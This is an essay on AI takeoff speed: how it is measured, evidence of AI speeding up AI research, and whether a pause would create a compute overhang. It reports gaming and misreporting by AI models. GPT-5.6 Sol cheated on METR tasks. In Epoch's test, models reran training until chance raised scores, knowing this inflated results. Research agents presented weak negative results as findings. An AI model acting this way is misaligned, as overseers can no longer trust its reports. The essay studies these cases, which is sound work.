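# Judging AI policies whose effects depend on the speed of takeoff

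## What takeoff speed is and why it can reverse a policy's effect

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly matching human abilities to far surpassing them. Nobody knows how long one would last, and researchers' categories range from minutes to centuries. The length matters to governments because some policies that would lower the risk of catastrophe during a five-year takeoff would raise it during a five-month one. "Catastrophe" here means the worst outcomes, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems.

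Governments have to choose their policies before they know how fast takeoff will be. *AI Preparedness*, by the European think tank CFG, describes five paths for AI, from a plateau in progress to a takeoff in which AI systems automate their own improvement. Each path requires different responses, so a government that bets heavily on one risks being unprepared for the rest.

Takeoff speed is separate from "timelines", which concern when takeoff will start. A person can consistently expect takeoff to start early and proceed slowly, or to start in 2045 and take a few months. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers only timelines. It estimates when AI will do nearly all the work of AI research and development (R&D), but not what happens afterwards.

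### Measuring the speed

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom asked how long it would take to get from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence, and grouped the possible answers by duration. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The categories mattered to him because the duration determines which responses are feasible. In a fast takeoff, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost," so people have no time to react and must depend on preparations they have already made.

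These bins are too coarse for choosing policies. Takeoffs of three months and nine years both count as moderate, but a legislature could do almost nothing in three months and a great deal in nine years. The arrival of "human-level" AI is also hard to date, since AI systems outdo experts at some tasks long before they are competent at others.

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed measuring takeoff speed by economic growth. He defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. In a note for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo applied the same test to the past, looking for any time when world output had doubled over some period without having earlier doubled over a period four times as long. He found two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, based on very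 sparse records, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture.

Christiano's term "slow takeoff" is misleading. If the world economy doubles in four years, it grows about 19% a year, far faster than it ever has, and the whole takeoff could be over in less than a decade. Bostrom would have called that moderate. Two people with identical forecasts can therefore disagree about whether takeoff will be "fast" or "slow", which makes much of the older literature hard to compare.

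Output also lags behind AI capabilities. A developer can use a much stronger model internally before selling access to it, and factories, hospitals and ministries take years to reorganise around a new tool. AI could therefore pass the dangerous thresholds while growth statistics still look ordinary.

Other measures of takeoff speed don't depend on the economy. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes an earlier model by Davidson that tracked the gap between AI able to automate 20% of research tasks and AI able to automate all of them. *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a 2019 post that grew out of a summer research programme, goes further and proposes replacing calendar time with the amount of useful safety work that people can do between the two milestones. If AI tools made every computer scientist a hundred times as effective, even a short takeoff might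 leave room for plenty of work. This measure is close to what matters, but as a reply to the post points out, nobody knows how much safety work is enough, and people's output in a crisis can vary widely. Calendar time is a poor substitute, but it can be measured, and it is the unit parliaments and regulators use.

From here on, takeoff means the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at nearly all mental work. A fast takeoff lasts about a year or less and a slow one several years, with 18 months as a middle case. The two milestones come from AI Futures Project, which calls them Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI. It says a company has an Automated Coder when the company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. The second milestone is vaguer, and AI Futures Project says its own translation from research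 skill to general ability is very rough.

### How AI speeds up AI research

Takeoff is timed from automated software engineering because of a feedback loop. People increasingly use AI to write AI software. Better AI makes them faster, so the next AI arrives sooner and makes them faster still. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the loop with an early coding assistant that does perhaps 1% of the work of creating a new AI. Later systems might do 5% or 50%, and one that can do anything a person can do would do all of it.

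The loop stays weak for a long time and then strengthens abruptly. Suppose AI does its share of the research instantly and people do the rest at their old pace. Research then goes 1% faster when AI's share is 1%, twice as fast at 50%, and ten times as fast at 90%. As the share approaches 100%, the limit shifts from human labour to something else, usually the supply of compute (the chips, data centres and electricity for training and running AI). Researchers learn what works by running experiments, and experiments need chips however quickly someone writes the code.

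What happens next depends heavily on judgement. AI Futures Project separates coding from "research taste", meaning skill at choosing a direction, selecting experiments and learning from their results. An AI with better taste gets more progress out of each experiment, and so more progress out of the same chips. METR leaves this out of its simpler model, and notes that takeoff could be faster than the model implies if superhuman taste made AI development orders of magnitude more efficient. Pulling the other way, ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Bostrom put the contest into a formula, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* reproduces:

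rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. The rate of progress is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Once the AI supplies most of the effort, optimisation power grows with the AI's own ability. Whether progress accelerates then depends on how quickly recalcitrance grows.

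Suppose the multiple by which AI speeds up AI research first doubles in four months. If each further doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, five doublings take about 11 months. If each takes 1.2 times as long, five doublings take about 30 months. Both ratios come from AI Futures Project, which used roughly 0.7 in its earlier model and in December 2025 had a median of 1.2 when research taste was the only source of progress. A ratio below one gives a software intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates on a roughly fixed stock of chips. It would be hard to watch which path AI is on before choosing a policy, because the two paths are identical for the first four months and reach the second doubling only two months apart.

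Even the guide to Bostrom's chapter argues that his case for a fast takeoff is weak, partly because one project would have to produce most of its own inputs, which organisations rarely do. It gives the example of Google, where a search engine that works 10% faster might save its staff about 0.05% of their working time, far too little for the loop to drive an intelligence explosion.

Policy can influence the loop through compute, because a developer's chips have competing uses. The developer can use them for capability research, which makes models stronger, for safety research, or for inference, which means running finished models for paying customers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, bases several proposals on this choice. The Washington think tank IFP describes "pacing" as moving compute and talent out of risky automated research and into inference,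 new applications or safety work. The chips stay in place when their use changes, so a data centre that answers customers' questions this month can train a stronger model next month if the rules allow it.

### When the speed is given and when the policy changes it

A policy and the speed of takeoff can interact in two ways, which people often confuse. Sometimes the technology determines the speed, and the policy works well at one speed and badly at another. In other cases, the policy itself makes takeoff faster or slower.

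One approach to regulation is to wait until AI has injured people or caused a serious accident, find out what went wrong, and then write a rule to prevent it. A reasonable argument for waiting is that rules written before anyone has seen the systems they cover may aim at the wrong danger and prove hard to repeal. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "nearsightedness" for the related problem in safety research that early work may not help with the AI that actually arrives. There is also some evidence that societies respond to what they see. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, from 2023, attributes the surge of concern in that period mainly to impressive language models and less to advocacy.

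The approach needs time, though. Someone has to notice the harm and trace its cause, a legislature has to act, and an agency has to hire people who can enforce the result. If this takes two years and an accident happens in the first year of a five-year takeoff, the rule is in force for the last two years, when AI is most powerful. In a one-year takeoff, it comes into force after the takeoff has ended. Even gathering the evidence can be too slow. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explained that the International AI Safety Report needed an early update because a yearly edition could not keep up. AI Futures Project also objects that checking after the fact is no use against a failure that nobody can reverse, which holds at any takeoff speed. Waiting for harm works only if smaller accidents come before the large one, with enough time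 in between to learn from them.

A pause is different. Suppose governments forbid the training of stronger models while factories keep making chips. When the pause ends, developers have far more compute than they had at the start, and they can put all of it into capability research at once. AI Futures Project calls such compute "dry tinder" and warns that it could lead to a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed. Here nobody needs to have guessed the speed wrongly, since the policy has altered it. (The general name for such a store of unused means is an overhang, and how large the effect would be is disputed.)

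The possible outcomes fit in a small table, where each letter stands for the risk of catastrophe.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Without the policy | A | B |
| With the policy | C | D |

Most writers think B is larger than A. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that in a slow takeoff safety researchers would see the actual threat and could fit their work to it, and that public alarm might multiply the total effort, perhaps by a factor of hundreds. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* also rates slow takeoff as the more likely route to a good outcome, but more hesitantly. In a slow takeoff, very capable AI upends the economy and society well before anything superhuman exists, which causes problems of its own.

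A policy is speed-dependent in the plain sense if C is lower than A while D is higher than B, meaning that it helps in a slow takeoff and hurts in a fast one. Whether a policy fits this description depends on what would happen without it. Compared with no regulation ever, a rule that waits for harm is useless in a fast takeoff, so D equals B. It does damage if it replaces a rule that would have been ready in advance. People who disagree about reactive regulation are sometimes assuming different alternatives to it, and so putting different values in the top row.

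The pause could lower the risk at either speed, with C lower than A and D lower than B, and still raise the overall risk. This would happen if it turned what would have been a slow takeoff into a fast one and D is higher than A. Checking whether the pause helps at each speed separately would miss this effect.

The same confusion can arise when people read forecasts. In AI Futures Project's simulations, takeoffs that begin sooner also tend to be faster, largely because some assumptions, such as how much automation speeds up research, shorten both the wait and the takeoff. The pattern comes from comparing possible worlds where these assumptions differ, so it doesn't show that holding AI back would slow takeoff in ours. Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, suspects that a later takeoff would be extremely fast because so much compute would have accumulated by then.

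Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that technical safety researchers can reasonably assume a fast takeoff, because that is where early work matters most, but that people choosing a strategy shouldn't, because their choices may change how likely a fast takeoff is. Their example is neuromorphic AI, which copies the workings of the brain. If takeoff is fast, such a system would be bad to have because it would be hard to understand and control. But an opaque system may also be worse at improving itself, which makes a fast takeoff less likely, so they suggest it might be the better choice.

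Conversely, a policy may be worthwhile only if takeoff would be fast. AI Futures Project proposes that developers use an AI in their research only if it finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. If the usefulness of models for research doubles every 18 months, the newest model is about 1.4 times as useful as a nine-month-old one, so the rule hinders developers little and achieves little. If it doubles every three months, the newest model is eight times as useful, and the rule removes most of the AI assistance that drives the feedback loop. A sceptic who expects no intelligence explosion would therefore expect to give up fairly little by accepting the rule, which AI Futures Project lists as one of its advantages.

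## Measurements and forecasts of takeoff speed

As of December 2026, no company had announced an AI that fully automates software engineering, the point from which takeoff is measured, so all measurements so far come from the period before takeoff. Researchers can track how quickly models improve, look for signs inside AI companies that AI is speeding up its own development, test whether models can do research unaided, and build mathematical models of what would follow. These methods have not yet settled whether takeoff will be fast. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much extra research a company could do with a fixed stock of chips.

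### The trend in what models can do

METR's best-known measure is the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a human expert takes over each task, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that duration. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

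The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis allowing for error in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Cheating makes the horizons even less certain. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any earlier public model. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as success. METR regarded none of these figures as robust.

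If the trend holds anyway, models would reach year-long tasks in about 22 months, since a working year is about 2,000 hours, a little over six doublings from 27 hours. That is evidence about when takeoff might start, but hardly any about how long it would last, because a steady doubling beforehand is compatible with both fast and slow takeoff. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for heat. For example, going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may take more new skill than going from 100 hours to 200, in which case a constant doubling time could hide a slowdown.

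METR's original tasks were also tidier than real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR had acknowledged: a computer can score every task, no task involves other agents, and few tasks penalize mistakes. METR has since added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

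Time horizons look much shorter for work inside the AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses Google's and OpenAI's figures on their own staff's work, where AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI number includes Naam's correction for impossible tasks and faulty tools. An 80% success rate is a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%, but benchmark-based estimates at 80% are still more than 30 times as long. Naam also thinks the gap is widening. Models are nonetheless getting better at this messier work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

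### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The closest outside look at the feedback loop took place at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and test scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

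That would mean research was going about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. If AI does its share of the work instantly, that share is a little over 40%, a level at which the speedup still rises slowly as AI's share grows.

There are good reasons to treat the 1.9 estimate with caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing it risked giving others a roadmap for going faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices in the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists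 Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), released with the model in October, found no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's own progress, although AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code. The laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The new model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. In an interview that The News International published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

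The October measurements deserve more weight here than Kavukcuoglu's remark in an interview, although he may have seen something in November that they don't reflect. The article was about faster releases of Gemini models, and a company can release models more often without its capability index rising any faster. The October data support only the fairly narrow conclusion that AI can write most of a company's code without much effect on the pace of progress, as at DeepMind, where writing code was evidently not what held progress back.

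A steeper index doesn't prove there is a feedback loop either. The research group Epoch AI earlier found an acceleration on three measures of capability, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. Companies had targeted those subjects with reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards correct answers and works best where a computer can check them. A new training method can raise the index's slope once, without AI systems doing any of the research, whereas a software intelligence explosion would keep raising it.

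Measured acceleration also depends on which models are compared. IFP notes that Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had put its acceleration at 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. People who can test only public models may notice a speed-up late.

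### Whether AI can do the research by itself

In 2026 two groups tested AI on whole research projects, including the choice of what to try. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 3,000 hours each on GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and asked for a new training technique that would beat a strong existing one. It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper on that method.

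Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch allowed for how much its technique slowed training. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique gave no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. An AI researcher saves people less time than its speed suggests if they have to check everything it reports.

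Newer models did better, probably because their training data included the paper. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reimplemented part of the human method without mentioning it and still didn't fully solve the task. So the task is hard partly because a good idea is hard to carry out, not just to think of.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and further credits for experiments. The papers' original authors gave the agents' write-ups overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to the authors' own, but they tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic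 datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats and carried on.

Two papers is a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Bias is unlikely to explain every failure, though, because both agents also ignored the length limit. A repeat on one of the papers with another company's model and software produced nearly all the same failures.

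IFP cites a contrary result. Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety and improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. Kirgis and colleagues list what appears to be the same experiment among tasks with automatic scoring. If so, the findings are compatible, because agents are very good at searching for ways to raise a score but much worse at deciding what is worth measuring.

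The gap between AI's coding ability and its research judgement matters because takeoff starts once coding is fully automatic, whatever the state of research judgement. If good judgement comes years later, people will still choose the experiments during early takeoff, which will probably be slow. If it comes at about the same time, one of the main limits on the speed of takeoff will be absent from the start. Tests of particular models in mid-2026 can't show which will happen, especially as the newest models are already stronger, but the two abilities were clearly still far apart at that point.

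### How the forecasts produce a range

AI Futures Project's 18-month takeoff is a convenient middle case for testing rules, but it is an example, not a forecast. The project used it to show with concrete numbers how a limit on monthly risk might work, and wrote in the same passage that it was highly uncertain about takeoff speed.

AI Futures Project's forecasts come from a simulation. The forecasters choose values for inputs such as how much automated coding speeds up research, how quickly research taste improves and how fast ideas get harder to find. Each run gives a date for each milestone, and therefore a length for takeoff. Many runs with different values give a range. The forecasters don't agree on the values, so the organization tested its 2026 proposals separately on the median assumptions of Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland.

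A small disagreement about one assumption can produce a very different takeoff. Suppose again that the first doubling of AI's effect on research speed takes four months, and that each later doubling takes a fixed multiple of the time before it. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, would then take:

| Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 13 months |
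| 0.9 | 26 months |
| 1.0 | 40 months |
| 1.1 | 64 months |
| 1.2 | 104 months |

AI Futures Project's figure moved from the top row to the bottom row between its earlier model and its later one. The bottom row isn't its forecast, because the 1.2 leaves out every source of progress except research taste, and takeoff may not need ten doublings. But the figure changed this much without any takeoff to learn from, which gives a fair idea of how much the result depends on judgement. The simulation is useful for finding out what a set of assumptions implies and which of them matter most, but it can't test whether they are true.

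### Would a shortage of chips slow takeoff?

Imagine that AI multiplies a company's research labour a thousandfold while its chips stay the same. Progress would almost certainly be less than a thousand times as fast. How much less depends on how well extra thinking can stand in for extra experiments, which economists measure by the "elasticity of substitution". In a standard formula with equal weights on compute (C) and labour (L),

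research output = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

and the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ approaches zero the elasticity is one, and output becomes the square root of C times L. With C fixed at 1 and L raised from 1 to 1,000, the formula gives:

| Elasticity | Speed-up from 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 2 | 266 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even infinite labour would only double the pace, and a software intelligence explosion couldn't start unless better algorithms also reduced the compute that experiments need.

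The argument for a bottleneck is that AI research depends on experiments. The only way to find out whether a new training method works on a large model is to train one, which takes a great many chips. A million extra researchers would mostly be waiting for those chips. Small experiments need far fewer, but their results don't always carry over to large models.

People who expect an explosion reply that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, so progress loosens the limit that was supposed to stop it. Better researchers also waste fewer runs, because they choose more informative experiments and notice failures sooner. This reply is most convincing early in takeoff, when there is plenty of waste to remove.

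Evidence from inside the companies is suggestive at best. At Anthropic, METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding changed several times during the visit and it isn't confident. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so poor judgement stopped them well before they ran out of money. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount, which suggests that compute is already slightly harder to give up than staff.

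In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Yet the company's progress had only about doubled. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula turns 12 times the labour into a speed-up of about 1.8, close to what METR measured, which would suggest a slow takeoff. But METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, and in May METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing. If the true productivity gain was 3.6-fold, the same doubling fits an elasticity of one, and a thousandfold increase in labour would make research 32 times as fast instead of twice as fast.

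Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, think the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and they call for experiments. A useful experiment would give comparable research teams different amounts of compute and measure how much their progress differs. Until someone runs it, nobody can rule out either figure, 2 or 32.

### Signs that would come in time

An experiment on compute would be the most valuable of the possible signs because it could give an answer before takeoff begins. If the elasticity turned out to be low, a fast takeoff on existing chips would be much less likely, however capable the AI.

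The next ability to watch is research judgement. Owen and Bye plan to expand and repeat Epoch's test, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to try more papers with newer models. Epoch AI has also listed more than sixty AI research tasks and rated how far AI automates each, from 0 to 5, so that people can track which ones remain. A fast takeoff becomes much more likely if agents start producing papers that the original authors would accept while people still do some of the coding, and a slow one becomes much more likely if the authors are still rejecting the papers when coding is fully automated. Either result would arrive around the start of takeoff, provided that someone runs the tests on the strongest internal models.

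The pace of progress is a poor early guide to the speed of takeoff. The fastest and slowest paths in the table of doublings are only two months apart at the second doubling, too close for measurements as rough as METR's to distinguish. The third doubling arrives after 8.8 months on the fastest path and 14.6 on the slowest, so the difference becomes clear about nine months in, when the fastest path has only four months left.

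A government that wanted to tie rules to such signs would need figures from inside the companies, and OpenAI argues that AI laboratories should have to publish them. Even an evaluator with unusual access takes time to reach a judgement. As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic's warning line is the point at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years' progress in one. In August the company said it didn't believe its models had reached that line. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought it plausible that the models of 15 July already had. METR published that judgement on 5 November, nearly four months after that date, about as long as the first doubling in the example.

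## The argument that a pause stores up faster progress

A government that doubts it would recognise a fast takeoff in time could stop development before one begins. The best-known objection is that chips and better methods for using them would accumulate during the pause, creating an overhang that would make the eventual takeoff faster. After a two-year ban on training stronger models, two years' worth of progress might arrive in a few months. Safety researchers and legislators would then have less time with each new level of AI than they would without the ban.

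The argument became prominent in 2023. That March, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a debate held that September among people who all thought AI was dangerous. The organisers couldn't find anyone to defend a six-month pause, although many of the participants had signed the letter. Companies would probably need more than six months to prepare their next big model anyway, so the pause might change nothing. If it did delay anyone, one large jump would replace six months of gradual progress. Some supporters of restrictions replied that nobody wanted to lift every limit after a pause. They saw it as a stopgap while governments agreed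 on lasting rules.

### What builds up during a pause

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 essay by Zach Stein-Perlman, treats overhang as the extent to which leading developers could quickly make their models stronger if the rules let them. It can include unused chips (a hardware overhang) and better methods that researchers have developed on small models but not yet applied to large ones (an algorithmic overhang). Both would strengthen the first large model after a pause, but inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can identify new methods.

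In a 2026 essay on restraining AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, after a two-year pause a developer could do with one chip what had previously taken eight. Carlsmith's own concern is secret projects, which could match a paused leader in a little over two years with a tenth of the leader's compute, or in about four and a half years with a hundredth. He adds that algorithms might improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers would have less compute for experiments, or faster if AI automated the research.

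Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, observes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that meaningful algorithmic progress tends to go along with access to compute, which gives some support to the slower path. A reader commenting on *Cruxes for overhang* feared the opposite. Researchers who know they will get no more compute may look for deep efficiency gains that they now neglect, and some of those might work even better on large machines. Stein-Perlman said he would be surprised if such methods existed and companies weren't already looking for them.

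How much potential progress builds up during a pause depends on what the government stops. If it bans only large training runs, chips and algorithms can keep improving. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of perhaps ten years that would also end production of chips capable of training new frontier models. Two of them told Nautilus that factories would instead make chips that can only run existing models. The stock of training chips would stop growing, though those already in data centres would remain. The inference-only chips could still supply research labour once AI can do research, but their designers could restrict them to approved models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would limit the scale of training and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, including work on algorithms.

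### Would developers catch up?

A limit on training compute causes rapid progress later only if developers can largely catch up with where they would have been without it. AI Impacts compares two simple models. In one, an underlying curve keeps rising during the pause and developers jump back to it afterwards. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause delays everything by two years. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where.

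He suggests imagining that someone had trained a model in 2018, five years early, with as much compute as GPT-4. If it would have been almost as good as GPT-4, compute is most of what matters and catching up after a pause is easy. If it would have been much worse, developers need the years in between. There are good reasons to think they need at least some of those years, since a very large training run goes better if the developer has done one a tenth of the size a year earlier. Strong models also bring in revenue, investment and staff, and help with research. A pause weakens all of these advantages.

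*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a post from August 2023, makes a similar point about sequence. Developers need chips, algorithms, software for running huge training jobs and enough skilled people in one place. Much of the work of developing and assembling these has to happen in order, so it could take nearly as long after a pause as it would have without one.

One reader replied to the post with a calculation for a three-year pause. Three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, would give 64 times the compute per dollar. Better algorithms would contribute another factor of 64, and budgets that doubled every year would contribute a factor of eight. The first training run after the pause would then use about 32,000 times as much effective compute as one before it.

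That is too high, because the two Nvidia chips behind the fourfold figure came out about two years apart, not one. With a fourfold improvement every two years and the eight-month halving that Carlsmith cites, the total is about 1,400, which would still be an enormous jump. But the growth in chips, methods and budgets would also have happened without a pause, spread over three years, and the calculation assumes that a pause would not reduce it. It also assumes that a developer can use all of that growth at once, which is the point in dispute.

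People on both sides tend to overlook that catching up also determines whether a leading company that pauses alone loses its lead. If the company can jump back to the old curve, it keeps most of its lead. If it only resumes at the old rate, it falls behind, but there is little overhang. Critics of a pause often object both that the leader would fall behind and that an overhang would build up, as Astral Codex Ten does for the six-month version, but each objection is weaker to the extent that the other is true.

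### Precedents in other technologies

In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, searched for overhangs in the history of technology. He went through 21 case studies of technological progress and a database of 135 performance curves, several hundred graphs in all, looking for a clear trend, a pause, and then rapid growth back to the trend. He counted this pattern as an overhang only if something external, such as a war or a law, had stopped progress while an important input kept improving. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

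The land speed record was the closest match to a pause followed by faster progress. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War, during which engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Apart from one new record in 1947, little happened until 1963, when a jet-powered car first took the record. Two years of very rapid progress brought the record almost back to its old trend, and then progress stalled again. Optical cables fit the pattern better, but their pause was technical, because engineers needed three changes to work at once before they could build the next generation. People drank less after American Prohibition (1920 to 1933) than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper to make. Heninger knew of no good example, and concluded that AI would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause.

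A reader proposed as an example the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, after which the United States built aircraft carriers at an extraordinary rate. Heninger found no tonnage data accurate even to within a factor of two. The Second World War is also enough to explain the shipbuilding.

This evidence is weaker than several hundred graphs might suggest. Governments rarely stop a technology and then release it completely, so most of the graphs could not have shown an overhang. Many did show a pause followed by similar or slower growth, but Heninger doesn't say how many of those pauses had an external cause. In the land speed case, which came closest to meeting his conditions, progress sped up afterwards. The search is a decent reason not to treat full catch-up as the default, but it can't establish what would happen in the unusual case where a ban ends all at once.

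According to a comment on the AI Impacts blog, progress in a technology is usually limited by research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause. Progress in AI might instead be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper.

If so, the effect on takeoff could be large. Suppose a developer has 1,000 times the labour and its chips grow eightfold during a pause. Under the formula for research output used earlier, at an elasticity of 0.5, where compute is a severe bottleneck, the extra chips raise the speed of research from twice what it was with the original chips and labour to 16 times. At an elasticity of 2, where extra labour can largely replace experiments, they raise it from 266 times the original speed to 297 times. Stored chips therefore matter most where takeoff would otherwise have been slow.

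### Whether chips keep coming, and how the pause ends

The comparison with the land speed record may also fail because record-breaking cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so engine makers lost almost nothing when the record attempts stopped. AI developers, by contrast, are among the chip industry's main customers. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* expects a pause to reduce investment in chip design, factories, research and supporting infrastructure, and to draw fewer people into the field. It takes the 2023 chip shortage as a sign that manufacturers expand cautiously even in a boom, and would be more cautious still if their largest customers cut back.

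Several readers disagreed. They thought physical limits and Nvidia's near-monopoly explained the shortage, and that companies would keep buying chips to run their existing models. They have the better case if the pause covers only training. AI Futures Project suggests that during a temporary pause the government could require companies to spend all their compute on inference. Companies would then earn money from every chip during the pause and have a good reason to buy more. This rule makes a pause cheaper for the industry and easier to accept, but it also preserves demand for new chips to fill data centres. A pause that reduced revenue from existing models would leave a smaller hardware overhang, at a much higher economic cost.

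An overhang of idle or diverted chips does harm only if someone evades the rules or lifts them suddenly. AI Impacts lists several ways the rules could end: a law expires without renewal, a court strikes it down, or a foreign advance frightens the government into repealing it. An agreement between the United States and China could also collapse.

Heninger thought a pause was unlikely to end suddenly, since the coalition that wins a ban usually still exists when the ban is due to expire. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called for a halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, and scientists complied. A conference at Asilomar the next year replaced the halt with strict guidelines, some of which have since been relaxed. Matthew Barnett likewise argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, his contribution to the 2023 debate, that there was a considerable chance a pause would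 turn into a lasting ban. But the reward for breaking a ban on AI would grow every month as chips and algorithms improved, which wasn't obviously true of recombinant DNA.

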